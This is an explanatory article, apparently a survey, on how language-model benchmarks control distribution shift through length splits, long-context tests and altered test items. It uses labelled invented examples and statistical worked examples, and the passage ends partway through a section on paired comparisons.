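# Testing language models on longer, altered and harder texts, and the problem of test data in training data

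## What does it mean to control a distribution shift?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict which words come next, and can use what it has learned to answer questions, translate or write code. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. People use a benchmark score mainly to predict how well a model will generalise, meaning how well it will do on tasks outside the benchmark. The accuracy of this prediction depends on how the test items relate to the model's training data. Some benchmarks leave that relation to chance, while others control it, for instance by testing a model on longer texts than it was trained on.

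### The random split

For decades, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to handle human language, normally divided a collection of examples at random, trained a model on one part and tested it on the other. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes this division as the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. The resulting items are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. This means that training and test items come from the same source in the same proportions, and the test items differ only in that the model has not seen them. An i.i.d. test shows when a model has merely memorised its training examples.

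Models improved very quickly on such tests. Scores on GLUE, a suite of English language tasks, stood between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 and passed 90 within a year (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*). But a random split copies the quirks of the collection into both the training and test parts. In one popular task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In some datasets for this task, negation in the second sentence was a strong hint that the answer was "contradiction", so a model could often answer correctly without looking at the first sentence. The hint works equally well in the test part of a random split, so a model that relies on it still scores well.

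In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) tested models of that time on seven language tasks, comparing scores on random splits with scores on new samples from similar sources, such as articles from a different newspaper or tweets from a later day. Random splits overestimated performance on the new samples in all seven tasks. The largest gap was in detecting whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. A classifier built on the language model BERT removed about 80% of the errors that guessing would make on a random split, but only 45% on sentences from other books. If guessing gets half the answers right, those figures correspond to roughly 90% and 72% correct.

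The random split also ranked two versions of a program in the wrong order. When Søgaard and colleagues removed one component from a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, its score fell from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but rose from 0.927 to 0.930 on new text. The difference is small, though they report it as significant. A developer who relied on the random split would have kept the version that does worse on new text.

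### What changes and what stays the same

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data in its test. A little notation helps to say what kind of difference. Let x stand for an input, such as a sentence, and y for the correct output, such as a label. Then p(x) is the probability of meeting the input x, and p(y|x) is the probability that y is the correct answer once x is given. The two together describe the data:

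p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

In an i.i.d. test, both factors, p(x) and p(y|x), are the same for training and test data. In a covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. The test contains different inputs, or the same inputs in different proportions, but the correct answer to each input stays the same.

Experimenters who control a shift usually aim for a covariate shift, because errors are otherwise hard to interpret. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. If a model is trained on software reviews and then meets the phrase in a mascara review, with nothing to mark the change of subject, its mistake reveals very little. Hupkes and colleagues call such a change in p(y|x) a label shift, but *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook D2L, calls it concept shift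 and uses "label shift" for a change in how often each answer occurs. The chapter also shows why some assumption about p(y|x) is unavoidable. If every "cat" label in the training data became "dog" in the test data while the pictures stayed the same, no method could detect the change from the pictures.

Covariate shift is easier to handle. The standard correction weights each training example by p_test(x) / p_train(x), so that inputs that are more common in the test than in training count for more. As D2L points out, this requires that every test input could also have occurred in training. Suppose the training data contain only sentences of up to ten words and the test contains only longer ones. Then p_train(x) is zero for every test input, the weight is infinite, and no reweighting of short sentences will produce long ones. The model can succeed only if what it learned from short sentences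 also holds for long ones, which is what this kind of test is meant to check.

### A property, a rule and four sources

Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 619 generalisation experiments from 449 papers, and they describe the shifts in all of them with the same few parts. They begin with a base distribution, which covers all the data in an experiment, and a property of each item, which they write τ (tau). The property can be visible in the text, like the length of a sentence, or invisible, like the date of writing. It can even depend on a model, for example on how early in training the model learned the item. A rule f then looks at τ and returns true or false, and so decides where the item goes:

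p(x_train, y_train) = p(x, y | f_train(τ) = true)

p(x_test, y_test) = p(x, y | f_test(τ) = true)

An experimenter controls a shift to the extent that they choose τ, f and the data. Hupkes and colleagues distinguish four sources of shift, which differ in how much of this the experimenter can choose.

With a naturally occurring shift, the experimenter takes two existing collections, such as news from two decades, and chooses neither the data nor the rule that divides them. Topic, spelling, style and annotators' habits may all differ at once. Almost half of the experiments in the review were of this kind. With a split natural corpus, the experimenter still uses existing text but sets the rule. With a generated shift, one side is natural and someone constructs the other, usually the test side, to have a particular feature. In a fully generated dataset, a program or template produces both sides,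 and the experimenter controls the base distribution as well as the rule. SCAN, a set of artificial commands that researchers have often split by length, is an example. Only 11% of the experiments used fully generated data. Such data allow the most precise measurement, but Hupkes and colleagues found very few studies that check whether the results carry over to natural text.

### Twelve sentences, divided four ways

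An invented example illustrates the differences. The task is to say whether a sentence about a film is favourable, and the model is a simple rule that answers "unfavourable" if the sentence contains "dull" or "bad", and "favourable" otherwise.

| No. | Sentence | Words | Correct answer | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The acting was good. | 4 | favourable | right |
| 2 | The plot was dull. | 4 | unfavourable | right |
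| 3 | I loved it. | 3 | favourable | right |
| 4 | It was not good. | 4 | unfavourable | wrong |
| 5 | A fine film. | 3 | favourable | right |
| 6 | The ending was bad. | 4 | unfavourable | right |
| 7 | The acting was good and the music was even better. | 10 | favourable | right |
| 8 | My brother slept through it, and I envied him. | 9 | unfavourable | wrong |
| 9 | I have seen it twice and would not skip a third. | 11 | favourable | right |
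| 10 | The trailer was good but the film itself was dull. | 10 | unfavourable | right |
| 11 | I expected a bad film and got a very fine one. | 11 | favourable | wrong |
| 12 | The plot was dull and the ending was no surprise. | 10 | unfavourable | right |

Suppose first that we pick six sentences at random for the test half. On average, three will be short and three long, as in the training half. Only one of the 924 possible picks puts all the long sentences in the test half. We can learn almost nothing about the effect of length in particular from a score on this split.

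Now let τ be the number of words, and let f send sentences of up to four words to training and the rest to the test. The answers stay balanced, with three favourable sentences in each half. But every long sentence in the table contains "and" or "but", and no short one does. If a model fails, we cannot tell from this split whether the cause is the length or the joining of two clauses. Found text often has this problem, because the experimenter chooses the rule but cannot control what else varies with length. Somebody who generates the data could separate the two causes by adding long sentences with a single clause.

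For a test on altered copies, all twelve originals go into training, and the test half consists of copies with one deliberate change each. Such a change is called a perturbation, and the experimenter knows how it affects the correct answer. "The acting was good" might become "The lighting was good", which is still favourable. "The plot was dull" might become "The plot was never dull", which is now favourable, and which the simple rule gets wrong. The second change reverses the answer, but this is still a covariate shift, because the altered sentence is a new input and the relationship between sentences and their correct answers has not changed.

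The last division, adversarial filtering, tests only on the items that a chosen model gets wrong. The simple rule gets nine of the twelve sentences right, and those nine can serve for training. The test set is the other three, sentences 4, 8 and 11, so the rule gets none of the test items right by construction. These three sentences have little in common except that this rule fails on them. A different rule, which answers "unfavourable" only when the sentence contains "not", would produce a test set of sentences 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 and 12, and only sentence 8 would be in both test sets.

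Sorting by length leaves p(y|x) unchanged, because length depends only on the input. Selecting the items a model fails can change p(y|x), because failure also depends on the recorded answer. If an annotator had marked sentence 1 as unfavourable by mistake, the rule's answer would have differed from the label, and the mislabelled sentence would have gone into the test set.

None of these designs reproduces the conditions of using a model on new text. Søgaard and colleagues also tried controlled splits, which came closer than random splits to the scores on new samples. The mean squared difference was 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for splits by length, and 0.011 for splits that made the training and test sets as different as possible on a general statistical measure. The length splits still overestimated scores on five of the seven tasks. It seems that new text differs in more ways than any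 one property captures, and that a controlled shift is more useful for locating a weakness than for predicting performance in use.

### More than one training set

All of this assumes a single training set, but current language models have several. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers train it further on instructions, on people's preferences between answers, or on rewarded attempts at tasks. After that, a user can still describe a new task and give a few solved examples in the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it does not change the model's parameters.

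*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents these stages unusually fully, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data along with the models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A middle stage added 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and the developers then trained the models on long documents, using a further 50 or 100 billion tokens. Post-training had three steps, each with its own dataset: imitation of example answers, comparison of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. The stages overlap, because the developers deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the middle stage, so even the base model has been trained on material that looks like a test.

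The test data may or may not come from the same distribution as each of these datasets. Hupkes and colleagues therefore ask where the shift lies in every experiment, for instance between fine-tuning data and test data or between pretraining data and test data. (Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a narrower dataset.) If a researcher fine-tunes a base model on the six short sentences from the earlier set of twelve and tests it on the six long ones, the fine-tuning and test data differ completely in length. But there may be no shift between the pretraining and test data, because a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens very probably contains long sentences about films, and the researcher doesn't control what it contains.

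*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the risk that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, but still fail when the goal or the form of interaction changes. On this account, the prompt format and the scoring rule are also part of the test distribution, so two evaluations with identical questions may not be the same test.

### When nobody has checked

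Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for experiments presented as tests of generalisation although nobody has established that the test data differ from the training data. Sometimes the difference is only plausible on linguistic grounds. In other cases the training data are secret, as they were for the models evaluated on BIG-bench, a large benchmark with several tasks meant to measure generalisation. Sometimes the researchers had the training data but published no extensive comparison with the test data. The share of assumed shifts grew over the five years before their review, mostly in studies that tested a pretrained model directly. The reviewers suspect that large general-purpose corpora, often private, are the main cause, and they consider the trend a move in the wrong direction.

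When a model's pretraining corpus is open, researchers can check how common the wording of a test sentence is in it. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) does this with the pretraining data of OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3. The method counts how often each run of six consecutive tokens in the sentence occurs in the corpus, averages the counts and takes the logarithm. A low value means that the wording is rare in the corpus, but the same content may still occur there in other words.

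Researchers can instead build the training set themselves. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), the experimenters train a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, then put typing errors into a chosen percentage of the words in the test stories. They expect the original stories to contain no such errors, so the percentage sets the size of the shift. Training from scratch gives them control that they would lack with a pretrained model, but it limits them to studying a toy model. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody has yet tried strictly separating training and test data for large language models and verifying the separation on open training data.

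That separation fails most directly through contamination, which means that a model's training data contains test items or equivalent material. Contamination can inflate a score because information correlated with the answer reaches the model by a route other than the capability being tested, as Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato explain in *Benchmark Contamination* (2026).

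## What do tests that vary text length measure?

Researchers vary the length of test items in two ways. In a length split, a model trains on short sequences and is tested only on longer ones, which shows whether something learned at one length carries over to another. In a long-context test, the task stays the same while the text around it grows, usually within the length that the model's developers say it can handle. This kind of test measures how well a model uses a text as the text gets longer, and it may involve no distribution shift.

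### The SCAN length split

SCAN consists of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each paired with a sequence of actions. For example, "jump thrice" means JUMP JUMP JUMP. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) trained models on the 16,990 commands that need up to 22 actions and tested them on the other 3,920, which need 24 to 48. The property τ is therefore the number of actions, not the number of words in the command, which never exceeds nine.

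The study trained 180 configurations of recurrent networks, an older design that reads and writes a sequence one item at a time. The best configuration on the random split got 99.8% of the test commands right, while the best on the length split got 20.8%.

The network configuration that did best across all experiments scored 13.8% on the length split, and nearly all its correct answers were at the short end of the test range. Accuracy dropped sharply between 25 and 26 actions. The network also solved only commands of eight or nine words, although a shorter command can need just as many actions. For example, "jump around left thrice" has four words and needs 24 actions. In training, sequences of 20 or more actions had always belonged to commands of eight or nine words, so the network succeeded only on test commands that closely resembled its training data.

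The SCAN split also tests a combination of words that is missing from the training set. A command such as "jump around left thrice" needs 24 actions on its own, which is too long for the training set, so no training command contains this pattern. According to *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020), about 80% of the test commands contain it. A network could therefore fail most of the test because the combination is new to it, even if it had no trouble with long outputs.

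### Natural text divided by length

Variš and Bojar (2021), in *Sequence Length is a Domain*, applied the same idea to translation. They divided a large English–Czech corpus by the length of the Czech sentence (1 to 10 tokens, 11 to 20, and so on) and trained a separate transformer, the network design behind most current language models, on each group. They scored the translations with BLEU, which compares a machine translation with a human one by counting shared runs of words. In each test group, the model trained on sentences of that length scored highest.

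The groups also differed in size, with 30.9 million sentence pairs of up to 10 tokens but only 0.4 million of 71 to 80 tokens. Variš and Bojar think this shortage of data may partly explain why the models for the longest groups scored poorly. BLEU scores from different test groups are also not directly comparable, because the groups contain different sentences.

Raunak, Kumar and Metze (2019), in *On Compositionality in Neural Machine Translation*, avoided the second problem by lengthening the input without changing its content. A recurrent network translated 100 sentences from a German–English collection with a BLEU score of 30.19. When they joined the sentences in pairs, the score fell to 27.50. Since the network could already translate each half, this is good evidence that length alone can harm translation. The test was not a length split, however, because they had not limited the length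 of the training sentences. Further experiments suggested that the network's internal summary of a pair preserved the second sentence better than the first.

Longer text is not always harder, though. Søgaard and colleagues tested models on length splits, which put roughly the longest 10% of sentences in the test set, and the effect varied by task. They measured the share of a simple baseline's errors that the model removed. In a word classification task, this share fell from 0.527 on random splits to 0.232 on length splits. It hardly changed for labelling parts of speech. It rose from 0.681 to 0.720 for sorting headlines by genre, and from 0.125 to 0.196 for predicting the emoji in a tweet, perhaps because longer headlines and tweets contain more clues. A length split in natural text therefore measures the net effect of everything that changes with length, including things that make the task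 easier.

### Why models fail beyond their training lengths

One proposed cause is that longer sequences contain positions the model never trained on. Many networks process all the tokens of a sequence at once, so they need some way to represent the tokens' order. A simple method is to learn a separate set of numbers for each position. If no training sequence has more than 22 actions, the numbers for position 23 onwards are never trained. *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (2019) reports that convolutional networks, which are of this kind, have an accuracy near 0% on SCAN's length split, and attributes the failure to these learned positions. Variš and Bojar consider encoding the distance between tokens, instead of their absolute position, a promising alternative.

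Unseen positions cannot be the whole explanation. Variš and Bojar also trained transformers on tasks such as copying a string of 0s and 1s or removing its last character. The training strings had 11 to 15 characters.

| Operation | 0–10 characters | 11–15 characters (as in training) | 16–20 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the string | 62.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Add a character at the end | 59.1% | 100% | 0% |
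| Remove the last character | 0.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Reverse the string | 0% | 84.4% | 0% |

The models failed on every longer string, but they also did badly on shorter ones, where every position was familiar from training.

The failure on shorter strings fits a different explanation. A network that writes a sequence has to learn when to end it, and it can learn this from the typical length of its training outputs instead of from the task. In the translation experiment, models trained on short sentences produced translations that were too short. The model trained on sentences of 71 to 80 tokens produced outputs up to ten times too long when it translated sentences of up to 10 tokens.

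Lake and Baroni had tested how much stopping matters by telling their networks the correct number of actions. The best score on the length split rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, so knowing when to stop was a good part of the problem. But even with this help, accuracy fell from about 96% for commands with 24 actions to about 23% for those with 48, so the networks were also getting actions wrong before the stopping point.

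Longer sentences also tend to have deeper structure. "Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table" has one phrase nested inside another, and adding "on the floor" makes the sentence longer and the nesting deeper. Kim and Linzen (2020) built *COGS*, a test in which a model translates English sentences into logical formulas. The training sentences have nesting of depth 0 to 2, and some of the test sentences have depth 3 to 12. Models scored 96–99% on sentences like those in training and 16–35% on the generalisation set. Only two of the set's 21 kinds of generalisation concern depth, so these averages are weak evidence about depth in particular. The models did worse on new sentence structures than on familiar structures with new words.

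Variš and Bojar came closer to separating length from structure. They joined short sentence pairs until the Czech side had 51 to 60 tokens, trained models on the result and tested them on real sentences. Training examples made of two or three sentences worked about as well as real long sentences. Examples with about six very short sentences worked less well on test sentences of more than 40 tokens, possibly because such long sentences contain connections between words more than ten tokens apart. Most of the failure in this experiment seems to have come from output length, with structure adding to it in the longer sentences.

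### Length generalisation since 2025

All these explanations rest on the assumption that the short training examples contained enough information to learn the right rule. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, studied when this is true. In their idealised setting, a learner with unlimited computing power sees the correct yes-or-no answer for every string of 0s and 1s up to some length N, and chooses the simplest rule that fits all the answers. A 1967 result by E. Mark Gold implies that some finite N is enough for very broad classes of rules, but does not show how large N must be.

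For one class of rules, the answer is short. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and remembers only which of n states it is in. Training strings of length up to

N = 2n − 2

are enough to identify it. The reason is that two automata with at most n states each, if they differ at all, give different answers for some string of that length or less, so a wrong rule of this size would already have failed on the training data. To tell whether a string contains an even number of 1s takes two states, and strings of up to two symbols suffice. For a rule with ten states, the training strings must go up to 18 symbols, and there are 524,287 of those.

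Context-free grammars can describe nesting of any depth. No computable formula gives a sufficient length N from the size of such a grammar, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two context-free grammars describe the same strings. Chen and colleagues also give bounds for two classes of simple programs that resemble small transformers. With one layer, the sufficient length grows with the square of the program's numerical precision, and with two layers the bound grows much faster.

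These results affect how to interpret a model's failure on a length split. If the training sequences were too short to distinguish the intended rule from others, we learn little about the model from the failure. The results do not predict how a real network will behave, because real training uses a sample of strings and does not search for the simplest rule.

Real transformers often learn solutions that depend on length, even when the training data cover every length in the test. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, trained small networks to add up lists of numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. What transformers learned from lists of one length helped little with lists of another, and sometimes hurt. Recurrent networks did transfer what they learned between lengths, and models that transferred more within their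 training range tended to do better beyond it. This matches the string-editing results. However, recurrent networks failed on longer lists when they had to write out all the partial sums after reading the whole list.

Recurrent language models may fail on long texts for a reason that is quite easy to remove. Such a model compresses everything it has read into an internal state. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, propose that the models fail because long texts lead to internal states that never occurred in training. Training normally starts each sequence from an empty state. When each sequence instead started from the final state of a different one, 500 additional training steps, about 0.1% of the pretraining budget, extended the models' range from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000, meaning that they predicted late tokens at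 least as well as earlier ones. A model could pass this test while making little use of distant text, but performance also improved on tasks that require finding or copying information from far back.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes the output longer as well. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) examined whether these reasoning traces help with longer problems. They fine-tuned pretrained models to say whether statements in propositional logic are true, training some to write a proof first and others to answer at once. They trained the models on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

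Writing a proof helped when the statements were varied and the proofs fairly short, but hurt when the statements were similar and the proofs long. The largest difference was on versions of the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must hold at least two pigeons. On these, a model with 7 billion parameters did up to 50 percentage points worse with proofs than without. The models that wrote proofs made fewer ordinary mistakes, but many of their proofs never ended, so the old problem of learning when to stop has reappeared in reasoning traces. Tong and colleagues caution that their models learned from ready-made proofs, and that models that develop their own reasoning through reinforcement learning may behave differently.

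### The same task in a longer text

In a long-context test, the experimenter lengthens the text around a task and tries to keep the task itself the same. FLenQA, from *Same Task, More Tokens* by Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), does this with true-or-false questions that each require two pieces of information from a text. The text contains the two key passages and enough filler to reach a chosen length between 250 and 3,000 tokens. The filler can repeat the key passages or come from similar items or unrelated books, and the position of the key passages also varies. The average accuracy of models at the time fell from 92% to 68% at 3,000 tokens, even though they accepted much longer texts.

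Hsieh and colleagues built RULER (2024) from 13 tasks that a program can generate at any length. In some, the model must find facts planted in irrelevant text ("needle in a haystack"), which it can often do by looking for words from the question. In others, it must follow a chain of variable assignments, find the most common words, or answer a question from a text padded with paragraphs that do not contain the answer.

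NoLiMa (2025), by Modarressi and colleagues, removes this shortcut by using questions that share almost no words with the evidence. For example, the evidence might be that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might be which character has been to Dresden. Connecting the two requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% on texts of 32,000 tokens.

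These declines could mean that models fail to find the evidence, or that they find it but use it less well. Du, Tian and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025). They gave five models problems in mathematics, question answering and programming, and looked at cases where the models could reproduce all the relevant information exactly. Performance still fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew. It also fell when the filler was only blank space, when the evidence came directly before the question, and when they masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the relevant tokens.

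This is the strongest evidence here that length itself harms performance, apart from distraction and the difficulty of finding relevant information, but it does not show why. Masked tokens still take up positions in the sequence, so the cause could be how models encode position, as in the older work on length splits.

### One question in 27 versions

An experimenter can separate these influences by testing every combination of length, position and filler. Suppose a text contains the sentences "Ines left the blue key in the pantry" and "The blue key opens the chest", and the question is which room holds the key to the chest. The experimenter uses inputs of 1,000, 8,000 and 64,000 tokens. At each length, the two sentences appear together at the start, in the middle or at the end, and the filler is blank space, unrelated prose or similar sentences, such as "Omar left the green key in the attic".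 This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 versions of each question, so 200 such questions require 5,400 answers from each model.

To compare lengths, we can use retained performance, which is the accuracy A at length L divided by the accuracy at the shortest length L₀:

R(L) = A(L) / A(L₀)

The results for an imaginary model might look like this:

| Filler | Position of evidence | 1,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | Retained at 64,000 |
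|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank space | start | 96% | 94% | 90% | 0.94 |
| Blank space | middle | 96% | 93% | 88% | 0.92 |
| Blank space | end | 96% | 95% | 92% | 0.96 |
| Unrelated prose | start | 95% | 92% | 86% | 0.91 |
| Unrelated prose | middle | 95% | 88% | 72% | 0.76 |
| Unrelated prose | end | 96% | 94% | 90% | 0.94 |
| Similar sentences | start | 92% | 80% | 60% | 0.65 |
| Similar sentences | middle | 90% | 72% | 45% | 0.50 |
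| Similar sentences | end | 93% | 85% | 70% | 0.75 |

This one model's accuracy at 64,000 tokens ranges from 45% to 92%, depending on the version. Averaged over positions, the loss is 6 percentage points with blank space, about 13 with unrelated prose and about 33 with similar sentences. Only the loss with blank space is a reasonable estimate of the effect of length alone. With 200 questions, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the smaller differences between rows may be due to chance.

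In the rows with similar sentences, longer inputs also contain more misleading sentences. If each sentence has about 15 tokens, the shortest input contains about 65 of them and the longest more than 4,000. We therefore can't tell from the table whether the length or the number of misleading sentences lowers the scores. We could separate the two effects by using exactly 50 misleading sentences at every length and filling the rest of the input with unrelated prose.

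Retained performance puts models with different starting scores on one scale, but it can mislead. A model that falls from 20% to 18% retains 0.90, while one that falls from 95% to 76% retains only 0.80 but is still far more useful. Guessing also inflates the ratio. In FLenQA, the fall from 92% to 68% gives a retained performance of 0.74, but guessing gets half of all true-or-false questions right. If we count only accuracy above 50%, the models retained 0.18/0.42, or 0.43.

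The ratio also depends on the shortest length tested. If a test begins at 8,000 tokens, its ratio starts at 1 there and cannot show any loss at shorter lengths, where the whole decline in FLenQA took place.

### When the task grows with the text

In the key example, a longer text requires more searching but not more reasoning. Many questions that people ask about long texts do require more reasoning as the text grows. Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026), in *No More Free Lunch*, describe this difference with a measure they call corpus task complexity. They imagine an assistant that can answer any question about a few documents at a time, and count how many times they would have to consult it as the number of documents N grows.

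To find out when someone founded a company, one consults the assistant once per document, which makes N times. To find all pairs of documents that contradict each other, one may have to check every pair:

N(N − 1) / 2

Checking each of three documents once takes three steps, and so does comparing every pair of them. With 100 documents, checking each one takes 100 steps, while comparing every pair takes 4,950. Singhal and colleagues examined 12 established long-text tasks and found that the work in all of them grows only in proportion to the number of documents. They added ten tasks in which the work grows roughly with the square of that number or faster.

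They then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, separately on each task, using training texts of the same lengths as the test texts. As the texts grew from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, the average score fell from 0.910 to 0.788 on the 12 simpler tasks (retained performance 0.87) and from 0.851 to 0.511 on the ten more complex ones (0.60). Because the training covered every test length, unfamiliar lengths cannot explain either decline.

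The choice of task can also reverse a conclusion about model design, because a change that barely affects fact-finding can greatly lower scores on more complex tasks. Singhal and colleagues tested a form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates tokens to each other, that needs less computation. It lets the tokens of a document attend only to that document until the model reaches the question. This made almost no difference on the simpler tasks, but it lowered scores on the complex ones by about 27% at 2,000 tokens and 66% at 32,000.

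They also tested the fine-tuned models at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, lengths beyond those used in fine-tuning. At 128,000 tokens, the models kept between 28% and 100% of their 32,000-token score on the simpler tasks and between 4% and 14% on the complex ones. The base model can process up to 256,000 tokens without extension, so its context limit does not explain these results.

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on texts of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens and compared three abilities. Recall means finding a fact in the text. State tracking means working out the result of a series of changes, such as which cup hides a ball after many swaps. Pattern learning means predicting something new from many observations, such as a chess player's next move based on earlier games in the text.

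As texts grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, recall stayed fairly stable and state tracking declined steadily. Pattern learning sometimes improved at first, as one would hope with more to learn from, and then also declined. Some models lost up to 80% of their 8,000-token performance on the new tasks. At 512,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and the other commercial models in the study solved nearly all the recall tasks, some of which came from RULER. But when tracking cups, piles of coins and market orders, they often did no better than very simple strategies such as guessing. The models could not run code in these tests, though many real systems can.

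The decline in state tracking can't be attributed to text length alone, because longer texts in the cup task also contain more swaps. Suppose that a model carries out each swap correctly with a probability of 0.999, whatever the length of the text, and that one error makes the answer wrong. Its chance of a correct answer after T swaps is 0.999ᵀ, which is 95% after 50 swaps, 67% after 400 and 4% after 3,200. This hypothetical model's score falls sharply even though text length does not affect how accurately it carries out each swap. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could keep 50 swaps and add unrelated text between them, then keep the length fixed and vary the number of swaps. The same problem arises with puzzles whose solutions get longer as they get harder.

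The required output can grow too. In one of the complex tasks in *No More Free Lunch*, the model must restore the original order of shuffled passages, so its answer must list every passage, whereas the answer in the contradiction task is always three pairs. In LEAPS, the final answer to a cup question is short, but many models wrote out every swap first. Yen and colleagues allowed 16,000 additional tokens for this reasoning, and one Qwen model had reached item 817 in its list of swaps when it ran out of tokens. Raising the allowance from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes helped, but raising it to 32,000 brought little or no further improvement.

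## What do tests that alter the wording or content of items measure?

Researchers can change the wording or content of test items and compare a model's score on the altered items with its score on the originals. Many interpret a lower score as a sign that the model relies on surface patterns or remembers the test, rather than understanding the task. Whether they are right depends on what else the alteration changed.

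### What should happen to the correct answer

Some perturbations change the correct answer and others don't. An invented test item asks, "Nadia baked 12 loaves and sold 5. Did she have more than 6 left?" The answer is yes, because she had 7 left.

| Change | Altered question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| New name and an irrelevant sentence | Omar baked 12 loaves and sold 5. His oven is blue. Did he have more than 6 left? | stays "yes" |
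| One word reversed | Nadia baked 12 loaves and sold 5. Did she have fewer than 6 left? | becomes "no" |
| New numbers | Nadia baked 20 loaves and sold 15. Did she have more than 6 left? | must be recomputed (5 left, so "no") |

When the answer should stay the same, the test detects models whose answers change because of irrelevant details. Tests where the answer should reverse can also detect models that miss a relevant change. For example, a model that says "yes" to everything would get Omar's question right and look stable, but it would fail if "more" were changed to "fewer". Changing the numbers tests whether the model can carry out a procedure again, but it also gives the experimenter more chances to make a mistake in the answer key.

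### Early tests on language tasks

Jia and Liang (2017) built Adversarial SQuAD from a reading test in which models answer questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They added a sentence to each paragraph that resembled the question but did not answer it. The average score of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%.

Gardner and colleagues (2020) proposed contrast sets, for which people who knew the datasets well edited test items from ten of them by hand, making small changes that usually changed the correct answer. Models' scores fell by up to 25% on the edited items. *CheckList* (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2020) is a method for writing three kinds of tests: those in which the answer must stay the same, those in which it must move in a known direction, and simple tests of one ability, such as handling negation. In a user study, people with CheckList found almost three times as many faults in a model as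 people without it.

HANS, by McCoy and colleagues (2019), targets another shortcut in judging whether one sentence follows from another. A model may just check whether the two sentences share the same words. This gives the right answer for "The banker near the judge saw the actor" and "The banker saw the actor", but the wrong answer for "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". The shortcut works on half of the items in HANS and fails on the rest.

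*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) used HANS to compare models of different sizes. After one pass through the training data, the smaller version of BERT scored 97.3% on items where shared words gave the right answer and 3.6% on the others. The larger version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 99.6% and 92.4% after six passes. The two models were much closer on ordinary test items, at 83.8% and 89.3%. The altered items therefore showed a large difference that the standard test had mostly hidden. Better training removed most of the weakness within a few years.

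Bandel and colleagues measured reliance on the shortcut by subtracting the score on one half from the score on the other. This gap can shrink without the model getting much better at the task. After six passes over the training data instead of one, the smaller BERT's gap fell from 93.7 to 18.5 percentage points, but its average over the two halves rose only from about 50% to about 53%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model had largely stopped using the shortcut without learning much to replace it.

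Progress was also slower on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words. A model has to recognise, for instance, that "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" are different questions. The best model in the study scored 56.6%.

### Comparing the same items before and after

An altered test usually has a matching original for every item, which allows a more precise comparison than two overall scores. Suppose a model answers 200 questions in both forms, with these invented results:

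| | Altered form right | Altered form wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original form right | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Original form wrong | 12 | 38 | 50 |
| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

The score falls from 75% to 66%. Only the 42 questions with a changed result contribute to this fall. Let b be the number that the model gets right only in the original form, c the number it gets right only in the altered form, and n the number of questions. Then:

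fall = (b − c) / n = (30 − 12) / 200 = 0.09

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(42 − 1.62) / 200 ≈ 0.032

The fall is 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors to each side) of about 3 to 15 points. If the alteration made no difference, changed results would be equally likely to go in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would occur less than 1% of the time.

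With only the totals, a reader would have to treat the two scores as if they came from unrelated sets of questions. The interval for the drop would then run from about 0 to 18 points, and the drop might well be due to chance. Pairing narrows the interval because most of the uncertainty in each score comes from the choice of questions. A set with many hard questions lowers both scores but need not change the difference between them.

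The totals also conceal how many results changed. All three of these patterns produce the same scores of 75% and 66%:

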